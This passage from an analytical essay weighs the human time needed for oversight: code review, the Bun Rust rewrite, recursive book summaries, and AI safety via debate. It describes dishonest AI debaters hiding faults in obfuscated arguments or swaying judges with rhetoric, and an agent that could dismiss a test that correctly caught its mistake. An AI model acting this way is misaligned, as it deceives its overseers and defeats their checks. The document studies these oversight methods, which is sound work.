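Longer chains may not find more defects. Porter and colleagues studied 88 inspections of a new compiler at Lucent. They randomly chose whether one, two or four people reviewed each piece of code, whether a second team also reviewed it, and whether the author had to repair the known defects before the second team started. None of these choices made a significant difference to how well the reviewers detected defects, but some combinations greatly increased the elapsed time, which included waiting for busy people and for meetings. The experiment was small for so many combinations, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

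### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law describes a job in two parts. Only one worker can do the first part, which makes up a share s of the total, and any number of workers can divide the rest evenly. Compared with a single worker, N workers are faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

This factor stays below 1/s, however large N becomes. If one person has to do a tenth of a review alone, a thousand colleagues can't make the whole review ten times as fast. Preparing Sumner's translation guide was serial in this sense, because no agent could start translating until the guide was ready.

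The serial share s resembles S/W, the span as a share of the work, and both give the same ceiling on speedup. But under Amdahl's law everybody else waits during the serial part, while other reviewers can often work alongside the longest chain. For the three agents in the first section, s would be one third, so Amdahl's law gives 40 minutes for two reviewers, but they finished in 30 by rotating among the agents.

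Brent's bound is also 40 minutes. With s = S/W, Amdahl's law gives a finishing time of S + (W − S)/p, which is the formula for Brent's bound, so a greedy team never takes longer than Amdahl's law predicts.

### The Novelty Bottleneck

Jacky Liang builds on Amdahl's law in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. In this model, a task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces for the agents. If each of these has a fixed average cost per decision, the total human effort is

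H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃)E,

where the three constants are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. A task twice as large takes twice the effort. A better agent reduces the constants, but the effort stays proportional to the size of the task.

Liang acknowledges that this result is built into the model and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". The model assumes a fixed effort per decision, a fixed share of novel decisions and a fixed minimum of checking, so the total is almost inevitably proportional to E. Liang presents as less obvious the result that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or does not grow at all. This also depends on treating those quantities as constants. If an agent learned during a task, so that the novel share at decision t fell as 1/t, the effort of specifying would grow only as the logarithm of E. Liang accepts this and considers it the most likely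 way for the model to fail. The simulations in the paper can't rule it out because they use the same constants.

A second part of the model concerns teams. Let c be the human effort per decision and n the number of people. The elapsed time is

T = cE/n + kn,

where k is the time that each member of the team adds for everybody else, through discussion and through combining the agents' output. The first term falls as the team grows, and the second rises. Their product is always cEk, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best team size is therefore √(cE/k), and the shortest time is 2√(cEk). With the best team for each task, a task four times as large takes only twice as long. But if everybody is busy throughout, their combined time is 2cE, which is still proportional to the task, and half of it goes on coordination.

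The next table applies this formula to reading Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust at 400 lines an hour. Both coordination costs are assumptions, and the times are in hours.

| Readers | No coordination | 15 minutes per team member | One hour per team member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 195 | 198 | 205 |
| 23 | 85 | 91 | 108 |
| 44 | 44 | 55 | 88.3 |
| 88 | 22 | 44 | 110 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 | 210 |

Eleven eight-hour days give the team 88 hours. If each member adds 15 minutes to everyone's time, the team needs 24 readers instead of 23. If each member adds an hour, no team can finish in time, and even the fastest, with 44 people, finishes about 20 minutes late.

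The square root also follows from an assumption, the term kn, which suits people who all have to talk to one another. Reviewers who read separate files and put their findings in a shared list might need only a fixed briefing, and the elapsed time would then keep falling as the team grew. Some evidence suggests that reviewers can do without much discussion. Porter and colleagues cite an industrial study of 50 design inspections in which reviewers first found only about 5% of the defects in meetings, though another estimate is 25%.

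The formula also leaves out the span, which is the longest chain of reviews that must be done one after another. If the span grows in proportion to the size of the task, the elapsed time must too, even if talking to colleagues takes no time.

Liang also concludes that better agents make the best team smaller, because each person's agents produce more for the others to combine. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with the strongest agents. These numbers depend on parameter values that Liang chose and did not measure. In the formula, stronger agents reduce c and increase k, and either change makes the best team smaller.

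### When tests can replace a reader

A machine can do much of the checking if someone can state exactly what counts as correct. Liang says that tests or formal proofs could reduce the human effort of checking to a fixed amount, regardless of the task's size.

Bun was close to an ideal case. The agents rarely had to guess what Sumner wanted, because the old program already did it. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The agents could run them against the Rust version as often as needed without anyone reading the code. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in Gergely's Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, lists what a team would need to do the same: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how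 well it will work.

Kelley objects that the same test suite had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version, and asks why anyone should trust it with a million new lines. Part of the answer is that Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which rejects many of the memory mistakes that the tests had missed. By July the new version fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. But Kelley is right about behaviour that neither the compiler nor the tests covered. Sumner counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and the team had fixed them all by July.

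Two of the regressions suggest when a human reader would have helped. In one, the program did some necessary work inside a check. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users receive, so the work was removed too. The two pieces of code look almost the same, so a tired reader could easily have missed the difference. In the other, an agent used 64 where the original had at least 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. A comment beside the number marked it as a placeholder, so a careful reader would probably have caught the mistake.

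Reading a sample would not have reliably found either fault. If each of the 19 regressions came from a single line in a random place, someone who read 4.5% of the code would expect to see about one of them. A sample is much better at revealing mistakes that agents repeat, such as the empty functions, and those are the mistakes that new instructions can correct.

The rewrite also still contained some memory faults after passing every test. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. More seriously, it listed functions that were labeled safe but were not. A test can run such a function thousands of times without triggering the fault. Similarly, according to Rust's documentation for Miri, a tool that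 looks for memory errors as a program runs, a clean result covers only the runs that the tool checked. Sumner's team released the Rust version on August 20 (*Bun 1.4*, 2026), which left three months after the merge for audits and repairs.

Tests can be wrong. One of Bun's tests expected an error when the program read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so the test failed because the program had improved. According to michaellady, a late commit adjusted tests of this kind. A person or an agent had to judge that the tests were out of date, and an agent that is free to make that judgement can also dismiss a test that has correctly caught its mistake.

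Most new software has no earlier version to copy, so somebody has to decide what it should do. Liang points out that being able to check an answer is not the same as knowing which answer you want. If agents write the tests as well as the program, people need to read the tests. At 400 lines an hour, reading 100,000 lines of tests would take 250 hours.

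## Splitting one judgement among many people: recursive book summaries

A summary of a novel has no test suite, so somebody who knows the book has to judge it, and reading a whole book can take more than twelve hours. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly. Several of them split a hard judgement into small questions, give these to different people or models, and combine the answers step by step. The questions form a tree whose branches can be worked on at the same time, so Brent's theorem applies more literally to this kind of oversight than to permission prompts or code review.

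### Trees of questions

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, described a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer with the same machine. Each imitated person can consult further copies, so the tree of questions has no fixed depth.

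Iterated amplification trains a real system towards something similar. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a question by putting subquestions to the current model and combining its answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. One example in the paper is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The first subquestions are about usefulness, cost and risks. Usefulness is then split into the needs each design serves, its likely ridership and its general performance, and performance leads to questions such as how often the system will break down.

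Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model learns from people's feedback to score an AI system's output, and the system is trained on those scores. When the output is too long or too technical for a person to assess alone, systems trained earlier on simpler jobs help. For a fantasy novel, they might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. The assessment forms a tree, with the verdict on the novel at the root and aspects of its quality as the branches. The branches have to cover everything that matters, because the system could do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

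All three ideas assume that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. The research organisation Ought (2018) calls this factored cognition and tested it with people instead of models. In its strictest form, someone can work on each piece without knowing what the whole problem is.

### A tree of 1,111 tasks

If each question has ten subquestions, down to three levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 tasks. If each task takes ten minutes, including the time to combine the answers from below, the work W is 11,110 minutes, or about 185 hours. The span S is only 40 minutes, because the longest chain has one task on each of the four levels.

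Brent's 1974 problem had the same tree structure. An arithmetic expression is a tree with numbers at the ends of its branches and an operation wherever branches meet. In the book summaries, a person's judgement takes the place of each operation. The table gives the times in minutes, assuming nobody hands over a half-finished task.

| People | Lower bound, max(W/p, S) | Best time | Brent's bound |
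|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,110 | 11,110 | 11,110 |
| 20 | 555½ | 570 | 593½ |
| 100 | 111 | 130 | 151 |
| 278 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 51 |

By the work law, twenty people need at least 9.3 hours. In practice they need 9.5, because most of them have nothing to do near the end. Even if they choose badly among the ready tasks, they finish within 9.9 hours, so a manager doesn't need to worry much about the order of the tasks.

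The parallelism, W/S, is about 278, but a team of 278 people doesn't achieve a 278-fold speedup. They need four rounds to answer the 1,000 questions at the bottom and three more for the levels above, which takes 70 minutes in total. Finishing in 40 minutes requires 1,000 people, 900 of whom would have nothing to do after the first ten minutes.

Ought built software that scheduled people in almost exactly this way. In seven one-hour online sessions in late 2018, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one small part of a question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Ought originally planned for a human manager to hand out the parts, but this proved harder than expected, so the software assigned them instead. It prevented two people from working on the same part and made sure that subquestions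 were finished before the questions above them.

Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in the sessions. If the total work grows twelvefold when people split it up, a team needs twelve members to keep pace with one person working alone, even if nobody is idle.

### How OpenAI summarised whole books

The largest early test on real text came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model summarised each passage, then combined those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds. A typical book took about 224 summarising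 tasks, made up of 200 for the passages, about 20 on the next level, perhaps three above those, and the final one.

People trained the model, first by writing summaries for it to imitate. Later they read two or three of its summaries of the same text and chose the better ones, and a reward model learned from their choices. They looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of what mattered, and at the higher levels they also looked for larger themes instead of a list of events.

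At every level, people compared a summary only with the text directly below it. For the final summary, that text was a few lower summaries, so nobody had to read the book. But this meant a person could rightly approve a final summary that repeated somebody else's mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the book, but this would have complicated the system, and the model could not take in enough text to consult it too.

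People took more than 12 hours on average to read a full book, and over an hour more to write a summary. One task from the tree took 10 to 15 minutes, so a label took less than a fiftieth as long. The researchers estimated that in the time people spent producing 100,000 labels, they could have summarized at most 2,000 full books.

That comparison is between one task and a whole book. Checking every task in a tree would save no labour. People needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it, so checking 200 passages would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and writing a summary. The fiftyfold saving comes from leaving most of the tree unchecked, though dividing the book does let many people check it quickly.

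For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. People's summaries sometimes scored 5 or 6 too, but were much better on average. The model often produced a list of events and mixed up characters. One of its summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. The model is now six years old, so these results don't show how well current models summarise, but the method of dividing the checking does not depend on the model.

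### Checking a sample of the tree

To get a label, Wu and colleagues had a model write all the summaries below one point in the tree, then asked a person about that point alone. They began with the opening passages of books, moved on to the first branch, and finally sampled from the whole tree by choosing a level at random and then a task on it. If all four levels are equally likely, the final summary is drawn one time in four and any particular passage one time in 800.

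This rule favors the tasks that affect the reader most, perhaps too strongly. Reinforcement learning chose tasks in a similar way, and only about a third of them were passages, although passages make up nearly nine tenths of a tree. The researchers list this as one possible reason why a model trained on the whole tree did only about as well as one trained on just the first branch of each book.

Since the model had prepared the text in advance, no label depended on another, and any number of people could work at once. But to keep the story connected, the model read earlier summaries from the same level before writing each new one. This links the 200 passages into a chain, so the span is about 203 of the 224 tasks and the parallelism is only 1.1. If people had written the summaries under this rule, a second person would hardly have sped up the work. Without the links, the span would be four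 tasks and the parallelism 56.

Iterated amplification relies on sampling even more heavily. The person takes a single step on one question at a time, while the current model answers the subquestions. A second model learns to imitate the person's steps and then does most of the splitting and combining. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small computational tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to that algorithm, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The researchers say the experiment does not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

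Sampling saves time but leaves some steps unchecked. Checking 100 random tasks in the tree of 1,111 would take less than 17 hours instead of 185. If all 100 are sound, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 30 of the 1,111 are faulty. That may be good enough for a summary, but a safety review may fail because of one missed fault, and a single faulty task has a 91% chance of being left out of the sample.

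People check an even smaller share of the output when their labels are used to train a model. The labels on the book summaries were used this way, and nobody checked most of what the model wrote afterwards. Anyone who relies on such a model assumes that it treats new text much as it treated the text people checked.

### What gets lost between workers

Ought also tried splitting a problem over time. In its relay experiments, people took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles, each passing notes and code to someone new. A relay is a single chain whose span equals its work, so it can't save time. Ought wanted to find out whether people could make progress without knowing the whole problem.

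Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in total, and they solved four. The short turns don't explain all of the failures. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, which is less time than one person would have needed for many of them.

Still, the relays show how splitting work among people adds time. Suppose a puzzle takes an hour of work, not counting time spent reading what earlier players did. If each player reads for five of their ten minutes, the relay takes 12 turns, or two hours. If they read for eight minutes, it takes 30 turns, or five hours, and if they read for all ten, the puzzle is never finished. One player reported needing the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the earlier attempts. In the longest relay, 41 people took turns, and a mistake in one line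 of code was still there when the last person's turn came. Players did better when someone used part of a turn to tidy the notes and list clear next steps.

Splitting a book loses context in the same way. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance, but only the rest of the chapter makes that clear. The model saw just the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes a later remedy, which is to add passages from the original document when a model combines summaries. It finds that broad coverage of the source helps to keep the result faithful. Using the passages in place of the summaries risks a result that is too specific and misses the larger picture. People who combined summaries this way would have more to read at every level above the bottom.

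Some judgements may be impossible to divide. Wu and colleagues mention mysteries, in which an early detail becomes important only at the end, and novels in which love or resentment builds up through hints that are each too small for a chapter summary. More people, or more time per task, would not help, because each person would correctly leave out such details.

Ought (2020) came across the same problem in film reviews. Experts read a review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, while other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, and the claim passed only if every step did. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but the evidence for that reading was scattered through the text, so no short quotation could show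 it.

Without any evidence, the judges' guesses were no better than chance. With two layers of evidence, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, but only under settings that Ought chose after seeing the results. Other reasonable settings gave 55% to 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so each step needed several of them, and a tree took about 32 judgements on average. Repeating judgements multiplies the work but leaves the span unchanged, which suits a large team. Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Missing evidence is hard to notice when judging a single step, and several judges with the same partial view can easily all miss it.

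### The cost of writing the questions

A program can split up a book, but for most problems somebody has to choose the subquestions. In the tree of 1,111 tasks, 111 have subquestions. If writing each set takes five minutes, the work grows by about nine hours, or 5%. The span grows from 40 minutes to 55, because nobody can start on the bottom level until people on the three levels above have written their questions. The added time would be barely noticeable with twenty people working, but noticeable with a thousand.

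Whether people ask their subquestions together or one after another matters much more. In iterated amplification, the person sees the answer to one subquestion before choosing the next, which is often how people think. If everybody in the tree did this, only one task could be in progress at any time and the span would be the full 185 hours. Christiano and colleagues note that copies of a model do not have to run in parallel, so this is acceptable in their setting. A team of people would have to plan its questions in advance and would waste some of them.

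### Errors that pass upward

The book summaries got much lower ratings than the individual steps that produced them, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. Judging also got harder when the summaries from the level below were less coherent, and people agreed less often about which summary of them was better.

A simple model shows when this becomes serious. Let e be the chance that a person makes a mistake of their own in a task, and r the chance that they pass on a mistake from one of the ten answers below. If both are small, the chance Eₕ of a wrong answer at height h above the bottom is given roughly by

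Eₕ₊₁ = e + 10r × Eₕ.

If r is below one in ten, errors level off however tall the tree is, but above that they multiply. With e at an assumed 1%, the final answer is wrong about 2% of the time if people pass on one mistake in twenty (r = 0.05), and about 76% of the time if they pass on half (r = 0.5). People who combine answers therefore have to catch at least nine mistakes out of ten. In the book experiment, they could not see the original text, so they had nothing to check the answers against.

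*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) left open whether errors grow or die out, and suggested training some agents to look for the mistakes of others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such schemes have two remaining problems: the small questions still need judgement, and existing methods cannot combine answers that are uncertain and related to one another.

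The second problem is that somebody has to understand how the pieces relate, and that person needs much of the context that the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. If a conclusion depends on ten subclaims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is 35% if they are independent. It could be as high as 90% if they all rest on one shared assumption, and it could be zero if their failures never coincide. The ten people who checked the subclaims can't tell which case applies, because each saw only one subclaim.

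### Trees without people

Since the book experiment, AI developers have begun routinely splitting models' work into trees of tasks, mostly with no person involved at the branches. Recursive language models, which *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) builds on, search through a long text and call themselves on the relevant parts. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each subagent has the same tools as its parent and can start subagents of its own, down to a default depth of three.

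Here the model splits the task, solves the subtasks and often checks the results. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for solving its subtasks does not show that it chose the right ones. In its method, a parent agent writes a short list of weighted criteria for each subtask before the work starts, so that it can't adjust them to fit the result. The resulting reward helped when subtasks depended on one another but added little when they were nearly independent.

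Criteria written in advance would also give people something shorter to review. In the tree of 1,111 tasks, a person could read the criteria for all ten subtasks together at each of the 111 places where a parent divided its task. At an assumed ten minutes each, this would take 18½ hours, a tenth of the time needed to review the whole tree. The reviewer would learn whether the criteria were sensible, but would still be trusting the model's own marking of the answers.

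## Debate: judging one line of argument instead of the whole

A person who checks a random sample of a large tree of tasks will probably miss a single faulty one. In debate, a second AI looks for the fault, and the person judges only the point where the two AIs disagree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of scalable oversight for training AI systems.

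### The game

Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In one example, the AIs are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, so neither has to list every fact about Alaska and Bali. A debater who switches to a different answer partway through, such as Hawaii, loses.

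The judge therefore sees a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can watch one game between two professionals and learn which is probably better, without understanding the moves. The comparison holds only if both sides play well. The proposal also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which has to be tested for each kind of question.

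The verdicts serve as rewards in training, and afterwards the AI can answer without a debate. A reward model can learn to predict the verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. But a team could also use debates to review agents' finished work, and then someone has to spend time on each disputed item.

### From a million checks to twenty

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 2²⁰, about a million. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does 20 additions and one primality test instead of about a million tests.

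Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate a general theorem. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle problems in the class P. If an AI proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle problems in NP. When two AIs, Alice and Bob, take turns, Alice wins if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with her. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, over a polynomial number of turns, gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

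Optimal play may take enormous computing power, because Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

The halving trick also works on a long chain. If 1,500 actions each depend on the one before, a person who follows them from the start makes 1,500 judgements in sequence. If Alice instead states the situation halfway through, Bob can say which half contains the error, and 11 halvings lead to a single action. The span law still holds, because the person is no longer doing the same reviews. The trick requires each step to have a definite result, so that both sides can agree on what should have happened.

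In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob gives the address of one step he says is wrong. The judge reads the address and checks that step. For a computation built from m simple logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, so they estimate only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and bits are a poor measure of human time. One bit might record whether a contract clause is fair, which could take someone an hour to decide.

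### One path through the tree

In the tree of 1,111 ten-minute tasks from the book-summary section, a path from top to bottom contains four tasks. A judge who considers the dispute at every level spends at most 40 minutes, compared with 185 hours for the whole tree. If the AIs choose the path and the judge settles only the last point, judging might take ten minutes.

The span of the tree is also forty minutes, so one judge finishes as early as a team of 1,000 who checked everything. But the judge leaves at least 1,107 tasks unread, and trusts them because Bob would have steered the debate towards any fault he knew of.

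Within one debate, each statement answers the one before, so the rounds have to happen in order. The AIs carry out most of the rounds, which adds to the waiting time but not to the human work. The reviewer's work and span are equal, so a second reviewer can't make the debate end sooner.

More reviewers can judge more debates at once. By the work law, p people need at least Nr/p minutes to judge N debates that each require r minutes of judging. For 100 debates that each require 40 minutes of judging, ten people need at least 400 minutes and 100 people need at least 40. Any more than 100 people would have nothing to do. If we assume the AIs' turns add 20 minutes to each debate, the longest chain is 60 minutes, and ten people finish within 460 minutes as long as nobody sits idle while a judgement is ready to be made.

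Irving and colleagues say that a system acting in the world needs one debate per action. If each debate takes 40 minutes to judge, debates about 1,500 actions would take 1,000 hours, while looking at each action for one minute would take 25 hours. Debate saves time only when judging a debate about a question is faster than checking the answer directly. A single debate about whether the whole run was sound would be more likely to save time.

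### When the honest debater has limited computing power

Debate is useless if one debater can lie in a few seconds but the other needs centuries to refute the lie. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

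They consider a procedure of T steps, some of which require a human judgement, such as whether a published study has a clear flaw. Each question put to a person has length ℓ. The table gives their main results, without constant factors.

| Conditions | Honest debater's computation | Work of the judging procedure | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers are fixed, and the procedure uses memory S | T log T | S log T | a constant number |
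| The same, with cross-examination | T log T | ℓ log T | a constant number |
| Cross-examination, and the debater already has a solution to defend | T | ℓ log T | a constant number |
| Cross-examination, and people's answers vary at random | K²T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's replies, which makes a false story harder to keep up. K measures how sensitive the result is to human opinion. If the chance that people say yes to any question shifts by at most δ, the chance that the whole procedure ends in a yes shifts by less than Kδ. The honest side always wins when people's answers are fixed and at least three times in five when they vary. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

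In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find it clearly flawed. Bob disputes the estimate, so a group of people judge only that study. If about three quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins.

The number of judgements does not grow with the length of the procedure, but a manager can't assume it is small. When answers vary, the paper's protocol requires 192d² log 100 judgements of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. That is about 20 million even when K is 1. The figure comes from a proof that only needs some constant to exist, and a practical version would surely use far fewer. When K is as large as √T, the method no longer saves any judgements.

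The theorems also require the debaters to predict accurately how people would answer. Human answers define what is correct, and the paper leaves open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. The honest debater must also write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. For a large code change, this would mean explaining every piece of code in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

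### A fault that nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking the question into parts and expanding only the part in dispute, as with the primes. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested this kind of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error but no clue to where the error is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution for it.

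For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. He has to guess, and then guess again when Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones.

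In the tree of 1,111 tasks, which splits ten ways at each of three levels, a fault at the bottom could be in any one of the 1,000 bottom tasks. If Bob guesses where it is, he finds it once in 1,000 debates on average. At ten minutes for each final judgement, 1,000 debates take 167 hours to judge, the same as checking every bottom task.

### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the fault. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. Her reward in each round depends on how far Bob's new probabilities depart from his previous one, and on whether she named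 the right direction. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency gains more than she lost earlier.

In the prime example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. She gains very little, and Bob wins the debate without factoring anything.

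Bob could abuse this by giving low probabilities to sound subclaims, so the protocol needs honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Removing that majority would require overturning at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because any one failure can change the conclusion and the failures might never coincide.

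The main theorem concerns claims that can be split d times into q parts. On most questions, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Bob can hold any Alice's average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that he can shrink by computing more. Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so an obfuscated argument loses on average. The price is that a correct but delicate argument may lose as well, and many mathematical proofs are delicate in this sense. The earlier version of the theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which the July 2026 revision fixed.

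Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, instead of qᵈ. With ten subclaims, three levels and ρ equal to 4, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000, or about 11 hours of final judgements instead of 167. If every subclaim matters, ρ is 10 and training still needs 1,000 debates. Bob's computation also grows with 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and 33,000 for five, so the theorem suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The theorem concerns average rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate.

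### Experiments with human judges

Experiments from before 2025 are dated because their AI debaters were much weaker. The best known, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), avoided that problem by using human debaters. Its 19 participants included 12 from a university debating team. In each debate, two people who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

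More recent experiments use AI debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This is good evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs, although judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of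 the time.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway judges. They had AI debaters accuse two different suspects in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side used a trick such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have less effect.

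These judges had to spend a minimum time on each turn, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Even so, only 30% could say afterwards which side had used a trick.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the two in which the true accusation came first may just have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, so judges of these debates did little better than chance.

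Replacing the human judges with AI would save the most time, but the evidence conflicts. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, and people were 70.1% accurate. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2's verdicts from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models did not clearly improve, and a few got worse.

### What it costs to correct the judges

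If a person decides which way to go at each of the four levels and is right 84% of the time, all four decisions will be correct only about half the time, assuming the errors are independent. It is therefore safer to let the AIs choose the path and have the person judge only the final point.

Another remedy is to have several people judge the same thing at once, as in Ought's film-review experiment. The next table shows how many people would be needed for the majority to be right 90% of the time, if their errors were independent and each person spent 40 minutes.

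| Accuracy of one judge | Judges needed | Total human time | Share of the 185 hours for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
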